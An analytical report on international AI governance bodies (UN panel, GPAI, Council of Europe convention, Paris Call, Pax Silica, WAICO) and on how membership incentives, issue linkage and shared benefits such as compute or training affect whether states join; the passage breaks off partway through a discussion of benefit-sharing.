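# Membership incentives and linkage between international AI governance institutions

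## International AI institutions and how states become members

International AI institutions are the organisations, treaties and standing forums through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence together. The literature review *International AI Institutions* uses the term for both chartered bodies like the World Health Organization and loose coalitions like the G7. It collects forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by function. Some would only assess the science, while others would enforce limits on the technology or distribute access to it.

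A state participates in an institution when it is formally a member. Participation differs from compliance, because a government can sign an agreement to report AI accidents and then report none. How a state becomes a member depends on the kind of institution. For a treaty, a representative usually signs first, and the state becomes bound only when it ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature. A political declaration needs only a leader's signature and creates no legal duty. Some groupings choose their own members. A state can also become a participant without doing anything, as every member of the United Nations did when the General Assembly set up a dialogue on AI in 2025.

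Whether a state joins an international AI institution depends partly on which benefits it would get without joining. Suppose ten governments pay to test dangerous AI models and restrain their own companies when a test goes badly. An eleventh government that did neither would also be safer. Benefiting from others' spending or restraint without contributing is called free-riding. If enough states free-ride, the ten may also stop testing models and restraining their companies.

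One way to encourage states to join an institution is to offer a club good, a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders. Software for testing AI models could be a club good, but lower risk from AI is not, because states that did not help reduce the risk cannot be excluded from the benefit. Before the network of national AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed restricting benefits in this way through tiers of membership. States with an established institute would have votes and all the shared resources, while states with younger programmes would have some of the resources and no vote.

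Another remedy is linkage, which makes what a state gets or owes in one matter or institution depend on what it does in another. A government that licenses exports of advanced chips only to countries that accept safety inspections has linked trade to safety. Linkage is called membership linkage when joining one institution affects a state's right to join another, or the value of joining it.

One membership can bear on another in four ways:

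- **It can raise the other's value.** A state that has learned to evaluate AI models in one network will find it cheaper to keep a promise about evaluations made elsewhere.
- **It can lower the other's value.** A country that already receives AI training from one organisation gains less from a second that offers the same courses. Obligations can also clash, so that keeping one promise makes the next more expensive.
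- **The other institution can require it.** This is a prerequisite. A state must belong to the International Monetary Fund before it can join the World Bank.
- **It can rule the other out.** This is exclusivity. A country cannot sit in two customs unions that charge different tariffs on the same imports.

Prerequisites and exclusivity are deliberate, so evidence of them appears in charters and diplomatic threats. Changes in value may be unplanned, and an observer asking why a state joined can easily miss them.

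### The main bodies in December 2026

The UN has the broadest arrangement. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty experts serving in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states. Neither can bind governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has had non-binding AI principles since 2019 and incorporated the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024.

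The network of safety institutes began with ten members, counting the EU as one, and Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of leaders and company heads. States and companies signed the same text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies, with a note that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom,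 and nine companies, without the developer Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent tasks, but the same sentence in the Canadian text omits it.

Under the Paris Call, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to keep a means of shutting the models down. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential channel. All signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they recognise only the value of exploring whether a joint mechanism for doing so would help. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text sets no shared limits on risk. She also reported that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, though the United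 States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Two larger groupings have formed around the United States and China, and they compete for some of the same members. The American one, Pax Silica, concerns the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Not every signatory is a state, since the European Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

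Pax Silica's membership count also depends on which document is used. Thirty-five countries have signed its separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Only ten signed the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, on protecting sensitive technology. Combs (2026) lists them in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

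Pax Silica appears to select its members. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said in IANS's *AI security* (2026) that the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". An academic whom Fortune (2025) interviewed at the launch expected new members to be industrially relevant and willing to align on economic security. He placed the Emirates, which had joined the early talks without signing, in an "outer ring". Less than a year later, they were among the ten in San Francisco. The benefits offered are concrete but uneven. Helberg's examples included $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University.

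China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, gives the same number. In November, Mchunu (2026) reported 38 founding members and China's ratification in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a blog post relaying a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing. The figure of 29 is firmer until a roster is published. Because the ministry described China as taking the lead in ratifying, many of the 38 may have signed but not yet ratified.

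The counts below for the OECD partnership, the Council of Europe convention and the institutes' network date from 2024, and all three may have grown since.

| Body | Founder | Members | Who may join | What members owe | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 193 states in the Dialogue; 40 experts on the panel | Any UN member | Nothing binding | Scientific assessments and a voice in the discussion |
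| OECD and GPAI | OECD principles, 2019; GPAI, 2020 | 44 at the merger in July 2024 | States that share the founders' commitment to human rights and democratic values | Support for non-binding principles | Joint policy research and expert advice |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council of Europe, 2024 | 10 signatories on opening day, September 2024, including the EU | Council members, the EU and states that helped draft it; others by invitation | A binding duty to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A common legal standard and a seat among the parties |
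| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | States at the Seoul AI Summit, 2024 | 10 initial members, including the EU | No formal procedure as of 2024 | Voluntary technical cooperation | Shared methods for testing models |
| Paris Call | France, November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies on 10 November 2026 | Open to new endorsements | Political promises on evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting | Comparable test results and a shared repository |
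| Pax Silica | United States, December 2025 | 25 signatories in August 2026, by ITIF's count | Partners the coalition selects | Cooperation on supply chains and economic security | Investment, joint projects and, for some, aid |
| WAICO | China; agreement signed July 2026 | 29 signatories in July 2026; 38 founding members in November, according to Mchunu | Any sovereign state, by its proposed design | General aims; Xinhua reported no specific duties | Help in building AI capacity, chiefly for developing countries |

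Memberships overlap a good deal. Six of Pax Silica's seven founders, all but Israel, were among the ten initial members of the international network of AI safety institutes. Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both and have also signed the Paris Call.

### Entry rules and purposes

In political science, a regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge of the others. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg made the first systematic map of the AI regime complex in *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), coding more than a hundred institutions. Guey and co-authors summarise that work as showing that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has little division of labour. The map covers how institutions relate to one another but not what they value, and it ends before the newest bodies appeared.

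Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) took up both gaps in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft from June 2026. They used public documents to code fifteen instruments and institutions, starting with each one's "gate", the rule for which states may join. Their method has four gates: a body may admit states that share certain values, states with a certain capability, states from one region, or any state. Their results table adds a fifth label, "club", for the BRICS statement on AI and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits.

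They then scored how strongly each text emphasises various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1 apiece, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2 to +3. Of the fifteen, the EU's AI Act scores lowest at −2.0, and WAICO and the BRICS statement tie for highest at +2.0.

Bodies that screen members by values also stress rights and safety. All four (GPAI, the institutes' network, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe convention) score between −1.0 and −1.5, on the rights-and-safety side of the scale. The four that admit any state score between 0 and +2.0. Emphasis on closing the global divide in AI bears more directly on what institutions have to offer. On a scale from 0 to 2 for this emphasis, six of the eight Western and like-minded instruments score 0 and none scores 2, while six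 of the other seven score 2.

The pattern is plausible, but the sample is small and half of the open group is Chinese, consisting of WAICO and the 2023 initiative from which it grew. Without those two, the group contains only the UN arrangement, which scores 0, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which scores +1.0. Both still score higher than the values-screening bodies, though by less. The index is also slightly biased towards a development orientation, because it has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that fully stressed all five principles would score +1. Finally, the index counts "openness" towards orientation, which may build in some of the correlation between orientation and open membership.

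Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They have not tested whether independent coders would agree, they chose the two axes from theory, and their fifteen cases are a cross-section of a much larger field. Most importantly, they coded WAICO from its proposed design, before the July signing, so they compared a founding statement, which tends to be generous, with negotiated legal texts. They gave WAICO one point out of five for institutional machinery such as a charter and a budget, but it would probably score higher based on the signed agreement.

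The study states in advance what would count against its interpretation. It predicts that WAICO's members will come mainly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, with little overlap with GPAI, and that there will be no political condition on entry. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, which Xinhua named among the signatories, fit the first prediction, but four of the 29 signatories are too few to settle it. The study also cannot show that a values test keeps states away, because founders who care about rights may choose both the test and the agenda, and no governments were asked why they joined or stayed out.

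The obligations listed in the table pose the harder problem for anyone designing an institution. Apart from the Council of Europe convention, these bodies ask only for cooperation, support for principles or heavily qualified promises. States have joined quickly on those terms. Pax Silica more than tripled its signatories in eight months, and the Paris Call gained three states in a day. This is weak evidence of how readily states would join an institution that inspected data centres or capped the training of new models. Yet proposals are becoming more demanding. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

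Oversight of that kind would burden the states under it. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* expects many countries behind the frontier of AI development to make their participation conditional on a share of the benefits. That may be right, but it leaves out the countries at the frontier, which already have the benefits and would bear most of the restrictions. Both kinds of state can already belong to several AI bodies that require little of them, so it is unclear why either would accept burdensome obligations.

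## Working out whether a state will join

A state will accept burdensome obligations if refusing them would leave it worse off. To judge this, an analyst has to compare what the state would have as a member with what it would have outside, counting what it gets from bodies it already belongs to.

### The participation condition

Let v(S) be the net value to a state of the set of memberships S, meaning their benefits minus their burdens. The value of belonging to nothing, v(∅), need not be zero, because an outsider may gain from other states' restraint and may lose if they stop selling it chips.

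Suppose a state belongs to body A and is considering body B. It joins B if

v({A,B}) ≥ v({A})

The right-hand side is the state's outside option, a future in which other states run B without it. That future can differ a good deal from the present. Safety that the state would get from the others' efforts whether or not it joined appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The result depends only on what the state's decision changes: its fees, its lost sales, the software it could use as a member, and any restraint that other states would adopt only if it joined.

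A state's gain from joining B may also depend on whether it belongs to A. The two bodies are complements if membership of A raises the gain from B, so that v({A,B}) − v({A}) is greater than v({B}) − v(∅). They are substitutes if membership of A lowers it. Suppose a state would lose 6 by joining a safety treaty because it would have to hire foreign testers, but only 4 if it had already trained its own staff through a testing network. The network and the treaty are complements, although the state would still refuse the treaty unless something else offset the loss of 4. Two bodies that both offer cloud computing are more likely to be substitutes. A state might value either offer at 5 and the pair at 7, so once it has one, it will accept a burden of no more than 2 to get the other.

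### An example with two states

In the simplest case, values are additive, so belonging to one body does not change what a state gains or loses by joining the other. State X loses 3 by joining a safety body, and State Y loses 6. X gains 5 by joining a benefits body, and Y gains 4. A provider funds the benefits, losing 3 for each recipient, and gains 4 for each state that comes under the safety rules.

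If the bodies are separate, each state makes a separate decision about each one. Both states take the benefits without accepting the safety rules, so the provider spends 6 and gains nothing.

If the provider bundles them, a state must take both or neither. X gains 5 − 3 = 2 and joins. Y would get 4 − 6 = −2, so it stays out of both. The provider gives up 3 for X and gains 4, a net gain of 1.

| Arrangement | State X | State Y | Provider | States under the safety rules |
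|---|---|---|---|---|
| No benefits body | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate bodies | +5 | +4 | −6 | 0 |
| Bundled bodies | +2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Bundled bodies, with an extra 2 for Y | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Compared with separate bodies, bundling improves the provider's result by 7 but leaves X worse off by 3 and Y by 4, so the combined total does not change. But a provider that expected to end at −6 would probably not fund the benefits. Compared with no benefits body, bundling leaves X and the provider better off and Y no worse off. The condition therefore looks like a fair trade if the provider would not otherwise have given the benefits, and like pressure if it would have given them anyway.

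To bring Y in, the provider must give it at least 2 more. The provider would then give Y 5 to gain 4, reducing its own total from +1 to 0. No other side payment would do better, because Y loses 2 by joining and the provider gains only 1 from having it. If the body's rules require equal treatment, the provider must also give X the extra 2 and ends at −2.

The provider might lose less by reducing Y's obligations. Cutting them by a third would lower their cost to Y from 6 to 4, and Y would break even. If the provider's gain from Y also fell by a third, to about 2.7, the provider would lose 0.3 on Y instead of 1. An additional benefit would be better still if it cost the provider less than 1 and was worth at least 2 to Y.

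The least realistic assumption in the example is that every state's restraint is worth the same 4. Y might be home to several leading AI developers, which would make its restraint worth more. If it were worth 10 to the provider, giving Y an extra 2 would leave the provider 5 better off than leaving Y out. The provider would break even if Y's restraint were worth 5.

### Trading one issue for another

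X gives up 3 on safety in exchange for 5 in benefits, while the provider gives up 3 in benefits in exchange for 4 in safety. The provider could also pay X for its consent, but 3 in cash would only just offset what X gives up, whereas spending the same amount on benefits leaves X with a net gain of 2.

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett worked out the general case in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (International Organization, 1979). They observed that most well-known linkages of the time seemed to come from countries trying to extend their bargaining power from one area to another. The Nixon administration, for example, had pressed Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa. Tollison and Willett added a rationale based on mutual interest. If one country gains from an agreement on one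 issue and another country gains from an agreement on a different issue, each may reject the agreement that hurts it, yet both may accept the two together.

Adding issues can also ruin a deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines how adding or removing issues and parties can create or enlarge the range of terms that everyone would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate it. These changes also bring complexity and transaction costs that negotiators may not foresee. Suppose the provider in the example also demands a human rights review that leaves X worse off by 5 and the provider better off by 1. X's result falls from +2 to −3, while the provider's rises only to +2. Their combined result is now negative, so no side payment can keep X in.

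Something similar happened in the UN negotiations on the law of the sea in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, linked deep-sea mining to the right of passage through straits, though neither issue required the other. According to Haas (1991), in *When Knowledge Is Power*, the weaker countries had no other way to make the stronger ones put seabed mining under international control. They got their terms into the convention, but several of the states they most needed then refused it. The International Seabed Authority (2022) says the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and other industrialised states rejected it primarily because the nature of the mining regime had not been settled. Governments substantially rewrote the mining terms in 1994, but the United States still has not ratified the convention.

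Haas called this kind of connection tactical linkage, in which one side links inherently unrelated issues to extract a concession. The resulting agreements last only as long as the interests behind them stay the same. In substantive linkage, the parties share an understanding of how the issues affect each other and pursue them as parts of one goal. Haas also described an intermediate form, fragmented linkage, in which a coalition agrees on a broad goal but not on how to reach it, and uncertainty about the outcome helps hold the coalition together.

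These categories are not fixed. Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that new knowledge changes how governments define an issue and what they connect to it. An AI institution could benefit from this. Making chip exports depend on data-centre inspections already has a technical rationale, since inspectors would be looking at what the exporter sold, but making them depend on UN votes has none. A state that accepts the rationale for inspections may come to see them as part of having a safe chip supply, which raises the value of membership itself. A tactical linkage, such as one to UN votes, changes only the state's options, so the state has reason to escape it as soon as it finds chips elsewhere.

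### Why self-enforcing agreements stay small

No higher authority can compel states to join a treaty, so a treaty without a provider has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying to leaving. Using two models, Barrett (1994) found in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements* that when many countries share a resource, such treaties add little to what the countries would do on their own.

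A later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), has a version simple enough to work through by hand. Each country chooses whether to cooperate, for instance by cutting pollution. When z countries cooperate, each cooperator gets −c + dz and each outsider gets bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, b is how much each cooperating country adds to an outsider's payoff, and d is how much it adds to a cooperator's payoff.

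With five countries, b = d = 3 and c = 4, a country that cooperated alone would get 3 − 4 = −1, so none does. If all five cooperated, each would get 15 − 4 = 11. Suppose they can form a treaty whose members decide jointly whether to cooperate. Two members would each get 6 − 4 = 2, so they cooperate, and the three outsiders each get 6 without cooperating. An outsider that joined would get only 9 − 4 = 5, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating and both would get 0. The treaty therefore stays at two members, and the five countries get a total of 22, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

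In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/d, so raising the benefit of cooperation, d, reduces membership. A member stays only if its departure would lead the rest to give up. When cooperation brings each of them a lot, the rest will carry on without it, so it can leave safely. In a world of 150 countries where b and d are 1 and c is 149, every country will join, each giving up 149 to receive 150.

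Simulations in a study for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, produced the same pattern for rich countries paying poor ones to conserve species. In one run, full cooperation among twenty donors would have improved their total payoff by 1,823, but no more than three donors could sustain cooperation. In another run, 71 donors could sustain it, but for twenty of them the improvement was only 0.02.

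The study also explained why a long list of signatures is hard to interpret. Almost every country signed the Biodiversity Convention, which could mean either that it achieved nearly full cooperation or that it only recorded what countries would have done anyway. Barrett gave a similar account of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members, but it did not have to overcome a strong temptation to free-ride among its richest members. The same may be true of some AI safety measures. A government has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its companies' models, so a treaty requiring such protection might gain many members but change little.

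Barrett assumed throughout this version that members keep their promises, and the treaty stayed small all the same. The obstacle was participation, not compliance.

Other economists have shown that Barrett's result depends on the model. Karp and Simon (2012) dropped the specific formulas used in earlier work and identified conditions under which many countries join even though the potential gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate partially and found that a small coalition can grow large over time. They also found a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. Splitting the countries between two treaties seems to help less. In the model described in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional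 solutions*, when there were many countries, Barrett's result held for two agreements as well as for one.

For AI, the weakest assumption is probably that all countries are alike. A few states are home to most of the leading developers, so a treaty among two or three could cover much of the dangerous activity. A small coalition is therefore less worrying for AI than for the climate, but it may still leave out the right states, and the five-country example shows that even a handful can be too many.

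### Adding a club good to the treaty

A club good can hold a larger group together because a state that leaves the group loses access to the good. *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) examines an emissions treaty combined with an agreement to share research. A country that abandoned the treaty would still enjoy the cleaner environment, but it would lose access to its partners' technology. In the paper's numerical example, the threat of losing that access was enough to keep every country in the treaty.

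Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, asked whether countries would choose such an arrangement. In their model, P(c) is a member's payoff when the group has c countries, and Q(c) is an outsider's. A group is stable if P(c) ≥ Q(c − 1), so that no member gains by leaving, and Q(c) ≥ P(c + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining. For the linked agreement, they added the payoffs from the two issues, as in the example of X and Y.

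When an emissions treaty is linked to a research agreement, the linked agreement provably can never have more members than the research agreement would have alone. Once linkage has expanded the emissions treaty, each member would prefer to leave it and stays only because of the research agreement. A research agreement of the same size with no emissions duties would therefore be at least as attractive, and outsiders might still want to join it. By the same reasoning, if forty states would join an AI institution that offered benefits without conditions, an institution that attaches safety duties to those benefits should expect at most forty members. The proof assumes identical countries, so this ceiling is only a guide.

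Linkage also has a price for the countries that adopt it, since fewer of them now share research. In the case where the club good is fully excludable and outsiders do better than members, countries will agree to link if

P_emissions(linked) − Q_emissions(separate) ≥ P_research(separate) − P_research(linked)

The left-hand side is what a free-rider on emissions gains by joining the larger treaty. The right-hand side is what a research partner loses when the research group shrinks. Carraro and Marchiori's test is demanding because it requires unanimity and assumes that each country compares its worst result with linkage to its best result without it. Majority voting would make linkage easier to adopt, and negotiating costs would make it harder.

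The right-hand side can also be negative, because a club good may lose value as the club grows. Research partners gain partly by competing better against outsiders, and that advantage disappears when no outsiders are left. Early access to advanced chips could work the same way. Members might then oppose admitting more states, even when the safety rules would work better with them included.

X and Y would both vote against bundling, since it would cut X's payoff from 5 to 2 and Y's from 4 to 0. In that example, neither gains from the other's restraint. The provider can impose the condition only because it controls the benefits. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, the countries themselves may choose linkage because each is better off when the others cut emissions.

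The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Eichner and Kollenbach's *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers* found that research cooperation and technology transfer within a coalition can make the coalition larger. But when they calibrated their model to data, the stable coalition under a complete contract was still quite small.

### How ratification changes the sums

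So far each state has had a single value for each membership, but a positive total may not be enough when a government needs approval from particular people at home. Suppose X's 5 in benefits goes to its universities and hospitals, while its AI companies bear the 3 in costs. The country gains 2 overall, but if the companies' allies can block ratification, it will not join until someone compensates the companies or exempts them.

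Countries differ in how many people can block a treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. A leader's signature on a political declaration is therefore poor evidence that the country would ratify a treaty with the same text.

Haas used the term win-set for the range of agreements a negotiator could get accepted at home. Two governments can conclude a deal only where their win-sets overlap. In his view, years of talks between developing and industrial countries on a "New International Economic Order" failed because their win-sets never overlapped enough. Linkage can widen a win-set by giving more domestic groups a reason to support the package. If joining a safety body also secured chip supplies, for instance, support from cloud companies and manufacturers might outweigh opposition from developers who didn't want inspections.

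Legislators can also add their own linkage. After the Nixon administration negotiated a trade agreement with the Soviet Union, Congress made the trade concessions depend on freer emigration for Soviet Jews. The Soviet leadership found the terms humiliating and refused them. The case illustrates Sebenius's warning, with an issue that none of the original negotiators had agreed to add.

A narrow win-set can help in bargaining, because a negotiator who can show that the legislature would reject a worse deal may get better terms. Governments therefore have reason to exaggerate the opposition they face. In the example, X would gain by persuading the provider that X, too, needed an extra 2.

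### Four types of state

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed several possible AI institutions but left open how to induce states to participate in one that sets and monitors safety standards. What would induce a state to participate probably depends on its role in producing and using AI. The table gives four types of state, and some states fit more than one. The United States, for example, both develops frontier models and controls important parts of the chip supply.

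| Type | Examples | What it gains by joining | What it loses | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | United States, China | Restraint by its rivals and knowledge of what they are building | Speed, secrecy and some commercial advantage | Its models and its own restraint |
| Chip supplier | Japan, Netherlands | Assurance that other suppliers will not take the sales it gives up | Export income and freedom to choose its customers | Chips or the machines that make them |
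| Large adopter | India | Dependable access to chips and models, and a say in the rules | Freedom to set its own policy and to deal with rival groups | A large market, skilled workers and political weight |
| Poor adopter | Laos, Sierra Leone | Computing power, training and money | Scarce officials' time and some independence from the provider | Votes and legitimacy, and in some cases minerals |

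For a state developing frontier AI, the value of joining depends mainly on what its rival does. Suppose each of two such states loses 6 by restraining itself and gains 8 if the other does. Joining is worth +2 if it brings the rival in, but −6 if the rival will stay out regardless or join regardless, because joining then has no effect on whether the state gains the 8. An agreement that takes effect only when both have ratified removes both −6 cases. Many treaties have a minimum participation rule of this kind. In Barrett's model, such a rule can deter free-riding only if the remaining members would really be better off dropping the agreement when one leaves.

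A state that supplies chips has a similar problem with other supplier states. Ho and colleagues noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict sales to China of certain chips or chipmaking equipment. If only one did, its companies would lose revenue and the buyer might lose little. A supplier therefore has reason to join a body that coordinates restrictions if the other main suppliers join too. It can also demand a lot in return, because the arrangement may fail without it.

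A large adopter has fewer frontier companies to restrain, so safety rules restrict it less for now, but it may resent limits on what it could build later. Common standards could help persuade it to join. According to Ho and colleagues, developers may be unwilling to export powerful AI to countries whose regulation is inconsistent or unsuitable. If adopting the standards makes those exports possible, the safety body and a trade agreement complement each other. A large adopter is also the type of state best placed to compare offers from rival providers, which gives it better alternatives to joining.

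Poor adopters resemble X more than Y because they value the benefits highly and have little frontier development to give up. Ho and colleagues pointed out that these states may lack internet services, computing power and trained people, so a gift of one may be worth little without the others. For example, access to an advanced model does not help a ministry whose staff cannot use it. A package might be worth 5 to such a state even if each part is worth only 1 on its own.

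The easiest states to attract are therefore often those whose restraint matters least today. A body could use training and computing credits to recruit a hundred poor adopters and leave the development of dangerous models almost unchanged. It might gain legitimacy and prevent developers from moving to places without rules. But its designer should weigh those gains against the cost of the training and credits instead of counting every signature as a gain of 4.

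### How such estimates go wrong

Small errors can reverse a prediction. X joins by a margin of 2 and Y stays out by the same margin, but nobody can measure the value of a safety rule to a government that precisely. An analyst learns more by calculating what would change the prediction. X joins as long as the benefits are worth at least 3 to it, and an analyst can be fairly confident that they are without knowing whether the right figure is 4 or 6.

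Doubts about delivery can be enough to keep X from joining. If X thinks the provider has only an even chance of keeping its promise, the benefits are worth 2.5 to it, less than the 3 it would give up by joining. To join, X needs to think the chance is at least 60 percent. A provider will tend to overlook these doubts when it estimates whether X will join, because it knows its own intentions and X does not.

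Valuing a state's membership in each body separately and adding up the results counts overlapping benefits more than once. It also fails to account for costs that another membership has already covered.

States' decisions also affect each other. A forecast that considers each state separately, holding the others' decisions fixed, may predict that none will join, even if all would join if they expected the others to. It can also predict too many members if several states each assume that another will pay. States' announced intentions are of limited help, because a state may threaten to stay out in order to get a better offer.

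These values can change quickly. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. An offer of computing power that seems generous during negotiations may be worth little by the time legislatures ratify the treaty. By then, some states that had no dangerous models to restrain during the negotiations will be able to build them.

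Finally, an estimate of the benefits and drawbacks of joining is a test only if the analyst writes it down before the state decides, along with the conditions that would have led to a different choice. If the analyst instead sees that a state joined, concludes that the benefits must have outweighed the drawbacks, and then cites those benefits as the reason it joined, the same reasoning could explain any outcome.

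## Choosing the benefits that come with membership

After estimating what a state would lose by joining, a designer needs to find a benefit that the state values more. Chips, money and advanced models are valuable, but they give a state no reason to join if it can get them elsewhere. Some of these benefits would also undermine the safety rules they were meant to persuade states to accept.

### Five tests for a benefit

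A designer can put each candidate through five tests:

1. Can the provider deny it to outsiders? If not, states can have it without joining.
2. Does the target state want it? What matters is how much it adds to what the state already has.
3. Can the provider withdraw it? A member that would keep the benefit after breaking the rules has less reason to obey them.
4. Can the provider share it without spreading dangerous capability? A safety body should not hand out the means to build the models it exists to control.
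5. Can the provider afford it? The price may be money, scarce chips or control over decisions.

The table applies these tests to seven benefits. Hosted compute is computing power that a state uses over the internet while the chips stay in the provider's data centre. Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Benefit | Deniable to outsiders? | Who wants it? | Withdrawable? | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | Cost to the provider |
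|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Partly: few companies make them, but many countries can already buy them | States with electricity, data centres and engineers | Only future deliveries | High: owners can train their own models | Little money if buyers pay, but supplies are scarce |
| Hosted compute | Yes | States with trained developers | Yes, at once | Moderate: the provider can restrict what users run | High at scale, but adjustable |
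| Access to models | Yes for closed models, no for open-weight ones | Most states with good internet access | Yes if the provider hosts the model, never after a download | Low to high, depending on the model and its safeguards | Low per user, high for whole populations |
| Money | Yes | Nearly all poorer states | Only future payments | Low, though recipients could buy chips with it | High, and often unpopular at home |
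| Training | Yes, but other providers offer it | States with few specialists | Only future courses | Low for basic skills | Low |
| Safety information | Partly: it can leak, and withholding it may endanger members | Developers and states with testing staff | Only future information | Moderate: a report of a weakness can help an attacker | Little money, but companies guard their secrets |
| A vote on the rules | Yes | States that the rules would affect | Yes, if the charter allows suspension | None directly | No money, but some control |

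Hosted compute is the best option overall. The provider can cut it off, and can let users run existing models but not train new ones. But it does little for a state that has nobody to use it.

Voting rights are easy to grant and can be taken away. The UN suspended Lebanon's in 2023 for non-payment, as Curl (2024) noted in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*. But a vote is worth having only if the body decides something that matters to the state. Each new vote also dilutes the influence of the frontier developers, whose restraint the body needs most.

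Safety information is a special case because an accident in a non-member state that received no warning could also harm neighbouring members. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China to prevent collisions in space, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025). An AI body could likewise send urgent warnings to all states, while reserving its testing tools and technical staff for members.

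Some of the tests conflict. The most capable models and chips are the most attractive benefits but also the most dangerous to share. If the provider can easily withdraw a benefit, it has leverage over members, but states will value the promise less. The charter can help by listing the breaches for which a member loses its benefits and letting the whole membership decide whether one has occurred.

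### What states could share, and why

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. The first is to speed up growth and development in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values. The third is geopolitical. A state with frontier developers might share benefits to win partners, get others to adopt safety standards, or strengthen defences against shared threats such as pandemics. It might also hope that a rival with a share of the benefits would suffer less from losing a technological race, and so have less reason to cut corners on safety.

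They also set out three things that states or companies could share:

- **The resources for making AI.** These are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool compute and allocate it by agreed criteria, much as European states pool money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could subsidise cloud services. Sharing resources does the most for self-determination, but trained people may leave: reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.
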